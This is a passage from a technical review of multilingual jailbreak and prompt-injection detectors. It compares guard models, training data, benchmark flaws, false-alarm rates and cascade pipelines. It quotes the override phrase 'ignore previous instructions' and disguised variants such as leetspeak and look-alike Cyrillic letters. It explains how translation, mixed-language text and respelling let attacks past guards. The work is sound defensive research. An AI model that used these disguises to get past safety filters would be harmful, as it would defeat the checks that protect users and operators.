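SEALGuard had a recall of 97.2%, a precision of 98.9% and an F1 of 98.05%. Given the size of the test set, these figures imply that it flagged about 0.6% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged about 1% of them and caught half as many attacks.

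The comparison favours SEALGuard because its training and test prompts come from the same collections and the same translator. The harmless prompts also come from the Alpaca dataset and the plainly harmful ones from BeaverTails, so a classifier could score well by recognising each dataset's style, the weakness that Fomin measured. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of SEALGuard reached an F1 of 97.3%, so the test may be easy. Adding harmless prompts with alarming wording would make the test harder, as Balani and Panda found with their probe.

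### MLJailDe's training data

Jiang and colleagues had far less data for their detector, MLJailDe. They took 300 harmless prompts and 300 jailbreaks in English, set aside 30 of each for testing, and translated the remaining 540 for training. The ten target languages were Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili. For each prompt and language, the procedure was:

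1. A language model writes three translations and translates each one back into English.
2. A language model scores how well each back-translation matches the original, from 1 to 5. Translations that score below 4 are out.
3. A harmless prompt has to produce much the same answer from a language model after translation as before. A translated jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer.
4. The best translation that passes both checks goes into the training set. If none passes, that prompt has no version in that language.

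After filtering, there were 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks, including 270 English originals of each kind. The filter kept about 73% of the 2,700 possible translations for harmless prompts and 36% of the 2,700 for jailbreaks.

The third step removes jailbreaks that no longer work, but it makes the training set uneven. Half of the English prompts are jailbreaks, compared with a third of those in the other languages, so the detector could learn to rate prompts as less likely to be jailbreaks when they aren't in English. To correct the overall imbalance between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, Jiang and colleagues give each jailbreak a weight of 0.64 in the loss and each harmless prompt 0.36. The weights are the same in every language, so they don't correct the difference between English and the rest.

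### The contrastive loss

The detector turns each prompt into a vector and is trained on the weighted classification loss and a contrastive loss at the same time. The contrastive loss moves the vectors of prompts with the same label closer together and those of prompts with different labels further apart.

Take a prompt i from a batch of 64. Let P be the other prompts in the batch with the same label and N the prompts with the opposite label. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity of prompts i and j, and let τ be a constant, here 0.1, that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The contrastive loss for prompt i is

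L(i) = −(1/|P|) Σ log [ e^(s(i,p)/τ) / ( Σ e^(s(i,q)/τ) + Σ e^(s(i,n)/τ) ) ],

where the outer sum runs over every p in P, and the sums below the line run over every q in P and every n in N.

Suppose the batch has just one other jailbreak and one harmless prompt. If jailbreak i has similarity 0.8 to the other jailbreak and 0.6 to the harmless prompt, the fraction is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶) ≈ 0.88,

and the loss is 0.13. If the two similarities are the other way round, the fraction is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the loss by raising the first similarity and reducing the second.

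Jiang and colleagues describe the aim as bringing together prompts with the same intent, but the formula uses only the labels. Training therefore moves a Bengali jailbreak towards every jailbreak in the batch, whatever their intent, and not particularly towards its English original. When they counted only translations of the same prompt as matches, the detector caught every jailbreak but raised many more false alarms.

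The total loss is 0.55 times the contrastive loss plus 0.45 times the classification loss. With the contrastive loss alone, recall was 100% and precision 50%. Half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, so the detector flagged every prompt. The contrastive loss arranges the vectors but doesn't train the classifier to identify the malicious group.

### How much each part contributes

The experiments of Jiang and colleagues show a huge benefit from translated training data and little clear benefit from anything else.

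| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts only | 97.2% | 10.6% | 19.1% |
| Unfiltered translations | 95.0% | 98.5% | 96.7% |
| Filtered translations, ordinary classification loss | 96.7% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Filtered translations, weighted loss, no contrastive loss | 93.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Full method, best of five runs | 99.7% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Full method, average of five runs | 98.0% | 96.6% | 97.3% |

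The headline F1 of 98.5% is the best of five runs, which ranged from 96.6% to 98.5%. Unfiltered translations gave 96.7%, within that range, so the filter's benefit could be chance. The evidence for the contrastive loss is mixed. Removing it cut F1 to 94.3%, but a plain classifier that lacked both the contrastive loss and the weights reached 96.8%.

The base model may matter as much. MLJailDe uses the DeBERTa encoder, and its F1 rose to 99.5% when Jiang and colleagues switched to the multilingual version of DeBERTa.

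### What 60 test prompts can show

Jiang and colleagues split the English prompts before translating them, so no test prompt has a translation in the training set. The published percentages are consistent with this, since they work out to exactly 270 English prompts of each kind in the training data. A random split can still place one jailbreak in the training set and another that uses the same template in the test set, which would make the second easy to detect.

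The test set consists of 60 prompts, each in 11 languages, for a total of 660. In the best run, the detector caught 321 of 330 jailbreaks and raised one false alarm on 330 harmless prompts. Two of the other runs raised about ten each, so the false positive rate varied from 0.3% to 3% between runs of the same method.

Even those rates are less certain than they look, because a harmless prompt that doesn't cause a false alarm in Tamil probably won't cause one in Telugu either. The harmless half of the set is therefore closer to 30 independent tests than to 330. A detector with no false alarms on 30 independent prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of 9.5%. The set is large enough to show that English-only training fails badly, but too small to show whether a detector meets a 1% limit on false alarms.

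The test set also influenced some of the choices. Jiang and colleagues measured F1 on the test set after every pass through the training data. It peaked at 98.5% after the eleventh pass and had fallen to 91.1% after the thirteenth. They don't describe a separate validation set for deciding when to stop.

Each test on an unseen language used a classifier trained on all the other languages. The average F1 was 97.1%. Nine languages had no false alarms and recall of at least 93.3%. Each missed jailbreak lowers a language's recall by 3.3 points, so most languages differ by only one or two prompts. Burmese was clearly the weakest, with 25 of 30 jailbreaks caught and two false alarms. It had no close relative in the training set, while most of the other languages did, such as Gujarati for Marathi. That can't fully explain the result, because Swahili had no close relative either and scored 98.3%.

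Long prompts are a separate weakness. MLJailDe reads at most 512 tokens, but the items in its speed test averaged 1,526, so it would have missed about two thirds of an average item.

### Guards that claim many languages

Two larger projects cover more languages and far more examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters from Qwen, Alibaba's model development team. Qwen claims they support 119 languages and dialects.

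The training set has over 1.19 million examples, some written by people and some by language models. About 94% are in 13 languages, led by Chinese (26.6%) and English (21.9%). The developers machine-translated their data into 15 additional languages, so for most of the 119 languages, the guards probably depend on what the base model learned before safety training.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on the application. Strict mode treats prompts with this label as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of toxic prompts.

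| Language | Share of training data | F1, strict | F1, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9% | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Russian | 5.4% | 91.9 | 68.0 |
| Japanese | 4.8% | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| French | 3.0% | 90.8 | 68.9 |
| Chinese | 26.6% | 90.6 | 62.4 |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| Italian | 2.7% | 88.0 | 74.7 |
| Korean | 9.9% | 86.2 | 54.9 |
| Indonesian | 5.4% | 75.3 | 54.9 |
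| 30 others, average | varies | 83.9 | 43.9 |

The 30 other languages average 8 points below English in strict mode and 31 points below it in loose mode. Loose mode can only remove alarms, so F1 falls because some of the removed alarms were correct. In most of the other languages, though not in Spanish or Italian, F1 fell further than in English, which suggests that the guard put more of the harmful prompts in the middle category. An operator who switches to loose mode to reduce false alarms would lose much more protection in Arabic than in English.

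The amount of training data doesn't predict these scores well. Spanish scores higher than Korean with less than a third as many examples. Indonesian has the lowest strict-mode score of the named languages, although it is the fourth most common in the training data. The report doesn't explain the Indonesian result, which could be due to differences in how people labelled that part of the benchmark.

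In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guards for 17 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai. They used 1.91 million examples, of which about 1.47 million are machine translations of an English safety dataset and 0.43 million come from real conversations with chatbots.

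On PolyGuard's own translated benchmark, its best model reached an F1 of 87.1% for harmful requests, compared with 68.0% for Llama Guard 3. It did worse on some datasets from other sources. Recall was 85% on an English toxicity set, 65% on a Ukrainian one and 46% on toxic tweets in Thai, even though PolyGuard's 17 languages include Thai but not Ukrainian.

Llama Guard 3 caught only 11.5% of the same Thai tweets, although *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, lists Thai among Llama Guard's eight languages. The low figures may partly reflect what the sets contain, since a tweet can be rude enough to be labelled toxic without breaking a guard's rules.

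### The same attacks in English and Russian

Oblakov and colleagues tested fifteen guards on 4,417 prompt injections, each in both English and Russian, which makes the two languages easier to compare. The table shows recall for nine of the guards.

| Guard | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 73% | 89% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | 83% | 93% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 74% | 84% |
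| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 83% | 90% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 79% | 86% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 90% | 91% |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 72% | 69% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 71% | 60% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 66% | 53% |

Ten of the fifteen guards caught more attacks in Russian than in English, and the other five caught more in English. One of the ten is the team's own HiveTraceGuard-Pro, whose Russian score is unreliable because its training data overlaps the test set. All three Llama Guard models did better in English, and Russian isn't among the eight languages that *PL-Guard* lists for them.

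The advantage for Russian has at least two possible explanations besides better detection. Oblakov and colleagues describe the English set as a translation, and translation may have weakened some of the attacks. The sets also contain no harmless prompts, so false positives are not counted, and a guard that flags Russian text too readily would get a higher recall for it.

A separate Russian test does include harmless requests. On unaltered text, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 3% of the harmless requests and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while Llama-Guard-4-12B flagged 7% and missed 38%. Qwen3Guard's lead over Llama Guard in Russian therefore doesn't come from flagging more requests of every kind. There is no matching English test to show whether Qwen3Guard itself is better in Russian than in English.

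The direction of the gap between languages can also depend on the test set. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had a slightly higher recall in Russian than in English on the Aya red-teaming prompts (92.6% against 90.7%), but a lower F1 in Russian on RTP-LX (86.3 against 91.2). WildGuard, whose training data is in English, did much worse in Russian on both test sets.

### Translated and native text

Translated test sets can overstate the accuracy of a guard trained on translations, because machine-translated text has distinctive patterns. SEALGuard used the same translator for its training and test prompts. The other two projects were more careful and used different systems for each. Jiang and colleagues used a language model for the training data and Google Translate, with a manual check, for the test data. Kumar and colleagues used two open translation models for training and GPT-4o for testing.

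Kumar and colleagues also trained versions of PolyGuard on translated examples alone, on real conversations alone, and on both. They compared the versions by F1 on PolyGuard's translated benchmark and by recall on outside collections of unsafe text.

| Training data | Qwen2.5 version, translated benchmark | Qwen2.5 version, outside sets | Ministral version, translated benchmark | Ministral version, outside sets |
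|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 85.0 | 79.8 | 84.3 | 77.1 |
| Real conversations | 64.7 | 82.3 | 63.1 | 85.8 |
| Both | 83.8 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 77.3 |

Training on real conversations instead of translated data lowers the score on the translated benchmark by about 20 points but gives the best recall on outside datasets, with less than a third as many examples. Part of this difference comes from shared topics and style rather than translation, because the translated benchmark and the translated training data derive from the same English dataset. The outside datasets contain only unsafe text, so they can't measure false alarms, which might increase along with recall. On a third group of benchmarks, which penalises false alarms, each model's scores with the two kinds of training data were within 1.5 points of each other.

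Kumar and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of data, which is a reasonable default because the combination never does badly. However, the Ministral version did 8 points better on the outside sets when trained on real conversations alone.

Removing poor translations seems to matter less than where the examples come from. When Kumar and colleagues removed low-quality translations from the training data, one version of the model improved and the other got worse. They suggest that training on rough translations may prepare a guard for badly written text in real use. The mixed result is consistent with the small effect of filtering in the MLJailDe experiments.

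They also paid three annotators per item to check a sample of 50 items in each of 16 languages. The annotators rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.94 between the majority labels for the originals and those for their translations. Translation therefore rarely changed whether an item seemed harmful, although the annotators saw both versions, which may have made them more consistent. Alpha between annotators was only 0.46, so they disagreed with each other about what is harmful far more than translation changed their judgments. That disagreement limits how high any guard can meaningfully score.

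### Mixed-language prompts

A system that translates first can leave part of a mixed-language attack untranslated, but a multilingual guard reads the whole prompt at once.

Kumar and colleagues tested guards on a dataset of harmful prompts that switch language partway through. The Qwen2.5 version of PolyGuard had an F1 of 94.1 on the English versions and 88.6 on the mixed ones. MD Judge, an open guard, fell from 91.2 to 50.0, while Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 80. On a second dataset, PolyGuard scored 87.9 in English, 83.0 on full translations and 85.1 on mixed text. Mixed prompts may be easier than full translations there because they keep some English words, which a guard trained largely on English data can use.

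None of these prompts was designed to defeat the guard being tested. An attacker could write the important words in whichever languages the guard handles worst.

### Harms that translated examples miss

A dataset translated from English covers the same topics as the original. It will contain few slurs for an Indian caste or rumours about a Kenyan election, because few people wrote about them in the English version. A guard can therefore do well in Hindi or Swahili on the topics that concern English speakers and still miss content that its own users consider harmful.

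The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is one of the few papers to measure this effect. Qwen3Guard's developers tested guards on an English benchmark translated into Chinese and on 1,412 Chinese prompts they had collected about politically sensitive topics. The scores are F1, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

| Guard | English benchmark in Chinese | Chinese political prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 88.0 | 88.6 |
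| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 87.2 | 48.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.0 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.3 | 19.8 |

PolyGuard scores almost as well as Qwen3Guard on prompts translated into Chinese but 40 points lower on those originally written in Chinese. Both sets are in Chinese, so language can't explain the gap. The second set measures agreement with Qwen's own policy, which counts false claims about government actions, historical events and public figures as unsafe. A low score may therefore reflect a different policy rather than a failure of detection. An operator outside China might not want a guard that blocks political speech on those grounds.

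Such differences make a single set of labels hard to defend for every country. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) offers a benchmark for African languages based on culturally grounded policies. Oblakov and colleagues list SingGuard and YuFeng-XGuard as guards that let the operator supply the policy when the guard runs. The operator can then add a local rule without retraining the guard, but the guard still has to recognise the slur or rumour in the language its users write.

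Culture affects jailbreak detection more than injection detection, because whether a request is harmful can depend on where the reader lives. An injection such as "Ignore previous instructions" has the same purpose in Swahili as in English.

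## Running the checks together and testing them

A multilingual guard model can check a Russian or mixed-language prompt without translation, but respelled text still causes it to make mistakes, and the model takes much longer than a phrase search. Operators therefore run several checks on each prompt. They have to decide which version of the text to give each check, how to combine the results, and how to test the checks together.

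### A pipeline step by step

The methods described so far fit together in this order:

1. Keep the original text unchanged.
2. Record which scripts each word uses, and identify the language of each sentence.
3. Make a normalised copy by applying NFKC, deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters.
4. Make a decoded copy from the normalised one by turning digits and symbols into letters and joining spaced-out letters.
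5. Search both copies for stored phrases, and score their trigram overlap with the attack corpus.
6. Give the original text to a guard model or an embedding comparison.
7. Send doubtful cases to a slower check, such as a larger guard model, translation followed by an English detector, or a person.
8. If the text passes, send the original to the language model.

Step 4 starts from the output of step 3 because a prompt can combine disguises. For example, "ignоr3" has a Cyrillic "о" and a 3 in place of the "e". Neither step produces a match by itself, because replacing look-alikes leaves the 3 and decoding digits leaves the Cyrillic letter. Running one after the other gives "ignore". The look-alike step must leave ordinary digits unchanged, because the full skeleton procedure would turn a "1" into "l" before the decoder could try "i".

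The trigram check is a partial backup if the decoder fails. "Ignor3 previous instructions" still shares 26 of 30 distinct trigrams with the stock phrase, a Jaccard score of 0.87.

Checking converted copies is safer than rewriting the prompt because a conversion mistake in a copy can only affect the verdict. A pipeline that rewrote the prompt would pass its mistakes on to the model, mostly in harmless messages, which make up most of the traffic.

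Rewriting also creates a security problem if the steps run in the wrong order. If a cleaning step deletes invisible characters after the phrase search, it can rejoin a phrase that those characters had split and pass unchecked plain text to the model.

Some prompts don't need every step, and an unnecessary step takes time and can only add false alarms. Unicode records each character's script, so a program can reliably tell that a word is Cyrillic. The program can then skip look-alike replacement for Cyrillic words in a Russian sentence, and apply it to words that mix scripts or to a lone Cyrillic word in an English sentence.

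Language is harder to determine, since identifiers often mislabel short texts. The pipeline can use the identified language to choose thresholds and phrase lists, but it shouldn't skip the guard model because an identifier labelled a prompt English. When the identifier is unsure, the pipeline can run the phrase lists for every language that uses the script.

### How errors combine

Suppose five checks each flag 1% of harmless prompts, and any one of them can block. If their errors are independent, a harmless prompt gets through all five with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, so the pipeline flags

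1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

of harmless prompts. To keep the total at 1%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%. Such a tight limit can be expensive, since even the strongest detector that Jacob and colleagues tested caught far fewer attacks at 0.1% false positives than at 1%.

Real checks aren't independent. An article that quotes "ignore previous instructions" may set off the phrase list, the trigram check and the embedding comparison together. If each of the five checks flags 1% of harmless prompts, the combined rate would be 1% if they always flagged the same prompts and 5% if they never overlapped. An operator can't calculate the combined rate from the separate rates, and has to measure it by running the whole pipeline on harmless text. Searching several copies of each prompt also counts as several checks.

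Overlapping errors also reduce how much combining detectors improves recall. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of two very different jailbreak detectors, each wrong on about 4% of prompts. It reports that only 23% of the errors overlapped and concludes that the detectors fail on different inputs. That is largely true, but if the errors were independent, only about 2% would have overlapped, so some prompts are hard for both detectors.

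### Any alarm, a weighted score or a cascade

Blocking a prompt when any check flags it gives the highest recall. If each of the five checks independently catches half of all attacks, together they catch about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). Requiring two flags would cut false positives from 4.9% to 0.1%, but it would also lower recall from 97% to 81%.

The two-alarm rule works badly for disguised and translated text because the checks detect different kinds of attack. If only the guard model can interpret a Russian attack, the rule will miss it unless another check also happens to raise an alarm.

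A weighted score combines the checks' scores s₁ to s₅ into a single number,

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅,

and flags the prompt if this passes a threshold. It lets strong evidence that a phrase is only a quotation offset an exact match. But equal weights have the same problem as voting. If the guard model gives the Russian attack 0.95 and the other four checks give 0, the average is 0.19. Weights learned from labelled prompts can correct this, provided the prompts include attacks in Russian and harmless Russian text. They may also need to differ by language, since a phrase list's silence means little in a language that it doesn't cover.

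With both methods, a harmless prompt has to go through every check. Running the checks in parallel reduces the delay to that of the slowest one, but the operator still pays for all of them. Stopping at the first alarm saves little, because most prompts never trigger one.

A cascade saves more by letting a cheap check clear prompts as well as block them. Only uncertain prompts go on to the expensive check. Suppose a 5-millisecond check sends on 10% of harmless prompts and 95% of attacks, clearing the rest, and a 150-millisecond check then flags 5% of those harmless prompts and 90% of those attacks. The totals are

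- false positive rate: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%
- recall: 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%
- average time for a harmless prompt: 5 + 0.10 × 150 = 20 milliseconds.

The slow check never sees the 5% of attacks that the fast one cleared, so improving it can't raise recall above 95%.

A minority of requests also take much longer than the average. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, report timings for their company's two-stage detector, in which about 10% of requests need the second stage. The median delay was 53 milliseconds and the mean 104, but one request in twenty took at least 571. If the prompts sent to the second stage are mostly in languages the first stage handles badly, speakers of those languages will wait longest.

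### What each stage adds

PromptScreen, a jailbreak filter from 2025, combined text normalisation with a linear support vector machine (SVM) in a multi-stage pipeline. Majhi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PromptScreen, compared this kind of classifier with others in a cascade called GuardChain.

A linear SVM scores a text as w·x + b, a weighted sum of its features, as in logistic regression. Training chooses the weights so that the boundary between positive and negative scores separates attacks from harmless texts by the widest possible gap. The features here are TF-IDF values for words, word pairs or short character sequences, plus eight simple measures such as length and the share of digits. A further step converts the score into a probability. The word version took 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor and cost an estimated $0.17 per million prompts.

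GuardChain's main version has three stages:

1. A set of regular expressions looks for phrases typical of injections and for shell commands.
2. LightGBM, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, scores the same kinds of features as the SVM. It blocks above 0.65, allows below 0.35 and sends on anything between.
3. Mamba-130M, a small language model retrained as a classifier, decides the rest on a graphics processor.

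The data came from nine public collections with 43,523 distinct prompts, 55% of them malicious. The first test used a mix of prompts from all nine collections. The second used the same test prompts, disguised with leetspeak, typing errors and invisible characters. The third used 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts from five collections that the second stage had not trained on.

| Setup | F1, mixed test | F1, disguised | Attacks caught, new collections | Harmless flagged, new collections |
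|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.948 | 26.0% | 3% |
| Regular expressions, then LightGBM | 0.909 | 0.942 | 27.8% | 3% |
| All three stages | 0.911 | 0.942 | 40.2% | 7% |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.927 | 97.5% | about 41% |

The regular expressions made the pipeline worse on the mixed test. LightGBM alone made 199 errors, whereas the pipeline's F1 of 0.909 implies about 600. If the regular expressions can only block a prompt or pass it on, they can't cause extra misses, so most of the additional errors must be false alarms, probably several hundred among the 2,756 harmless prompts. The different cut-offs in the cascade can explain only a few of the additional errors, because barely 2% of prompts scored near the middle. Majhi and colleagues report that the regular expressions are faster but don't discuss the loss of accuracy.

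The speed advantage would mostly disappear in normal use. The regular expressions decided 18% of the prompts in a test where over half were attacks, and ordinary traffic contains far fewer attacks. Disguising the text cut the share of prompts they decided to about 4.5%, as expected of pattern matching.

On the new collections, the regular expressions caught one attack, LightGBM caught another 888 and Mamba another 397. The other 1,910 got through, mostly because LightGBM scored them so low that they were never passed to Mamba. Majhi and colleagues call this confident miscalibration. TF-IDF gives almost no weight to words missing from the training data, so LightGBM rates an unfamiliar attack as safe rather than uncertain. Part of the difficulty is that the task changed, since some of the new collections, such as AdvBench, consist of plain harmful requests without any jailbreak wording.

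Sending every prompt to Mamba could cause many false alarms. Its recall was 97.5%, but its precision and recall together imply that it flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. Its training data may also have included the five collections. The same version of Mamba was used in all three tests, and the description of its training data doesn't say that those collections were left out. Gemma-2B, a larger model, had an F1 of 0.795 on this test when trained without the five collections and 0.997 when trained on the mixture that includes them.

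The results on the disguised test are a reason for running a guard model on both the original and the normalised copy when the words are in Latin letters. Meta's Prompt Guard had an F1 of only 0.085 on that test, which means it caught roughly one attack in twenty. Majhi and colleagues attribute this to a tokenizer trained on clean English. Checking both copies also adds a second chance of a false alarm, so the threshold would have to allow for that.

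### Harmless text with attack words

The question "Can I ignore this warning in my code?" contains "ignore", a word typical of injections, but is not an attack. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built the NotInject test to measure how often guards flag such text. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, and looked for those that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and three human raters narrowed the list to 113 words. The model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, which people reviewed. A third of the sentences contain one of the listed words, a third contain two, and a third contain three.

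The table compares the share of NotInject sentences that each guard flagged with its results on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks.

| Guard | NotInject flagged | Ordinary harmless flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
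| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

ProtectAI v2 shows the clearest effect of attack words, which tripled its false alarms. The first three guards flag most harmless text, whether or not it contains attack words. Llama Guard 3 flagged one sentence out of 339, but it missed most attacks. It is designed to detect harmful content, which an instruction override often doesn't contain.

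Prompt Guard's 73% false positive rate on ordinary text is hard to reconcile with the 2.9% that Jacob and colleagues measured. The difference may be partly due to which labels count as alarms. Prompt Guard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and Majhi and colleagues, who counted both, found a false positive rate of 95%. Anyone quoting a published rate should also give the labels and threshold used to measure it.

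To reduce false alarms in their own guard, InjecGuard, Li and Liu gave a trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged showed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens and retrained the detector from scratch with those texts included. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks. Continuing to train the existing detector on the new texts only reduced the share of NotInject sentences flagged to 31.9%.

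Adding 435 generated examples, mainly injections in formats such as emails and tables, had increased the bias. The examples raised recall by 6 points but also raised the share of NotInject prompts flagged from 24.8% to 35.7%. A team that adds translated or respelled attacks without also adding matching harmless text can expect a similar problem.

NotInject probably overstates how well InjecGuard performs, because Li and Liu used GPT-4o-mini with the same prompt to write both InjecGuard's extra training texts and NotInject's test sentences. On ordinary harmless text from other sources, InjecGuard still flagged one prompt in seven.

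Gate, the detector that Goehausen and Sousa tested, flagged only 2.7% of the harmless queries in NotInject, ranking fourth of the ten systems they compared, with Llama Guard 3 first. Gate might have ranked lower if it had not trained on other sentences from the same test, which the other guards had presumably not seen. NotInject contains far too few Chinese and Russian queries to show how often a guard flags harmless text in either language.

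### How test sets mislead

The usual way to test a detector is to split a collection of prompts at random, train on one part and test on the other. If the collection contains near-copies of the same attack, some will land in both parts, and the test will partly measure how well the detector recognises attacks it was trained on.

Goehausen and Sousa check for this in a pool of 16 public datasets with 12,111 texts. Their procedure is:

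1. Cut every text into overlapping runs of five characters.
2. Use MinHash to find pairs with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 or more.
3. Put linked texts into one group. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong together.
4. Divide the groups among five folds, so that no group is split.
5. Train on four folds and test on the fifth, until each fold has been the test set once.
6. Repeat with an ordinary random split and subtract the grouped F1 from the random one.

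The difference between the random-split and grouped scores estimates how much near-copies inflate the random-split score. Gate's published F1 of 97.4% comes from the random split, and the grouped score is only a diagnostic. A more cautious report would lead with the grouped score.

A cut-off of 0.8 also catches only close copies. A 100-character prompt has 96 runs of five characters, and one changed letter alters five of them. Two changes spaced apart give a similarity of (96 − 10) / (96 + 10) ≈ 0.81, while three give 0.73, which is too low to link the prompts. Leetspeak versions and translations fall far below the cut-off. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge this and plan to add embeddings. Developers who create the variants themselves can more simply give every version of a prompt the same identifier and keep them all in one fold, as SEALGuard's developers did with their ten languages.

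One of the other checks in the study can't detect leakage. It shuffles the correct labels and compares them with the detector's existing predictions, and a score no better than chance counts as a pass. But a detector that had memorised every answer would also pass. Retraining the detector on shuffled labels first would make the check useful. The study's software supports this, but the routine check omits it.

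Removing near-copies doesn't ensure that a detector is tested on attacks it hasn't seen. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that several of the best-known public collections are in the training data of the language models that modern detectors are built on. Prompts from one collection also share a style. In Fomin's study, six datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless text, so a detector could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Even on five datasets that contained both kinds, ordinary testing gave scores 12.5 points higher than testing on a dataset left out of training. Reweighting the examples and other standard remedies didn't close the gap.

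Tests of multilingual detection often lack harmless text in the languages they cover. If a test has attacks in English and Russian but harmless prompts only in English, a detector that flags all Cyrillic text would catch every Russian attack with no false alarms, yet be useless to anyone who writes in Russian. Majhi and colleagues tested only English. Goehausen and Sousa mention two multilingual benchmarks when they describe Gate's language coverage, but neither is among the 16 datasets behind the headline figures, so the 1% false positive rate may not hold in other languages.

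Choosing the threshold on the test data also inflates results. Goehausen and Sousa use one threshold for all 16 datasets, which prevents the most severe inflation. On BIPIA, a set of indirect injections, Gate has an F1 of 80.2% at that threshold, 7.8 points behind the best competitor. With a threshold chosen for BIPIA alone, the same detector reaches 91.9% and leads by 3.9 points. Goehausen and Sousa warn that comparisons with thresholds chosen this way use the test data twice.

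The shared threshold isn't fully independent of the test either. The study describes choosing it on the held-out predictions, with false positives limited to 1%, but elsewhere describes choosing it on separate validation data. With one threshold and thousands of texts, the bias from reusing test data should be small. It could be much larger for a team that sets a separate threshold for each language with only a hundred harmless prompts in each. That team needs two sets of harmless text per language, one to choose the threshold and one to measure the false positive rate, both covering the lengths and subjects found in its real traffic.

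### Limits that don't depend on detection

Attackers who know a detector and adapt to it get past it more often than fixed test sets suggest, as Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. A high score on public attacks is therefore no reason to give a model more access.

The limits on what the model may do have to hold even when every check misses an attack. If an assistant that reads a user's email can send a reply only after the user approves the text and the recipient, an injection that gets past the filter can't send anything by itself. If the assistant can send freely whenever the filter finds nothing, a single missed injection in translation is enough to get a message sent. A detector can safely tighten these limits, for instance by switching off tools after a doubtful result, but a clean result shouldn't loosen them.
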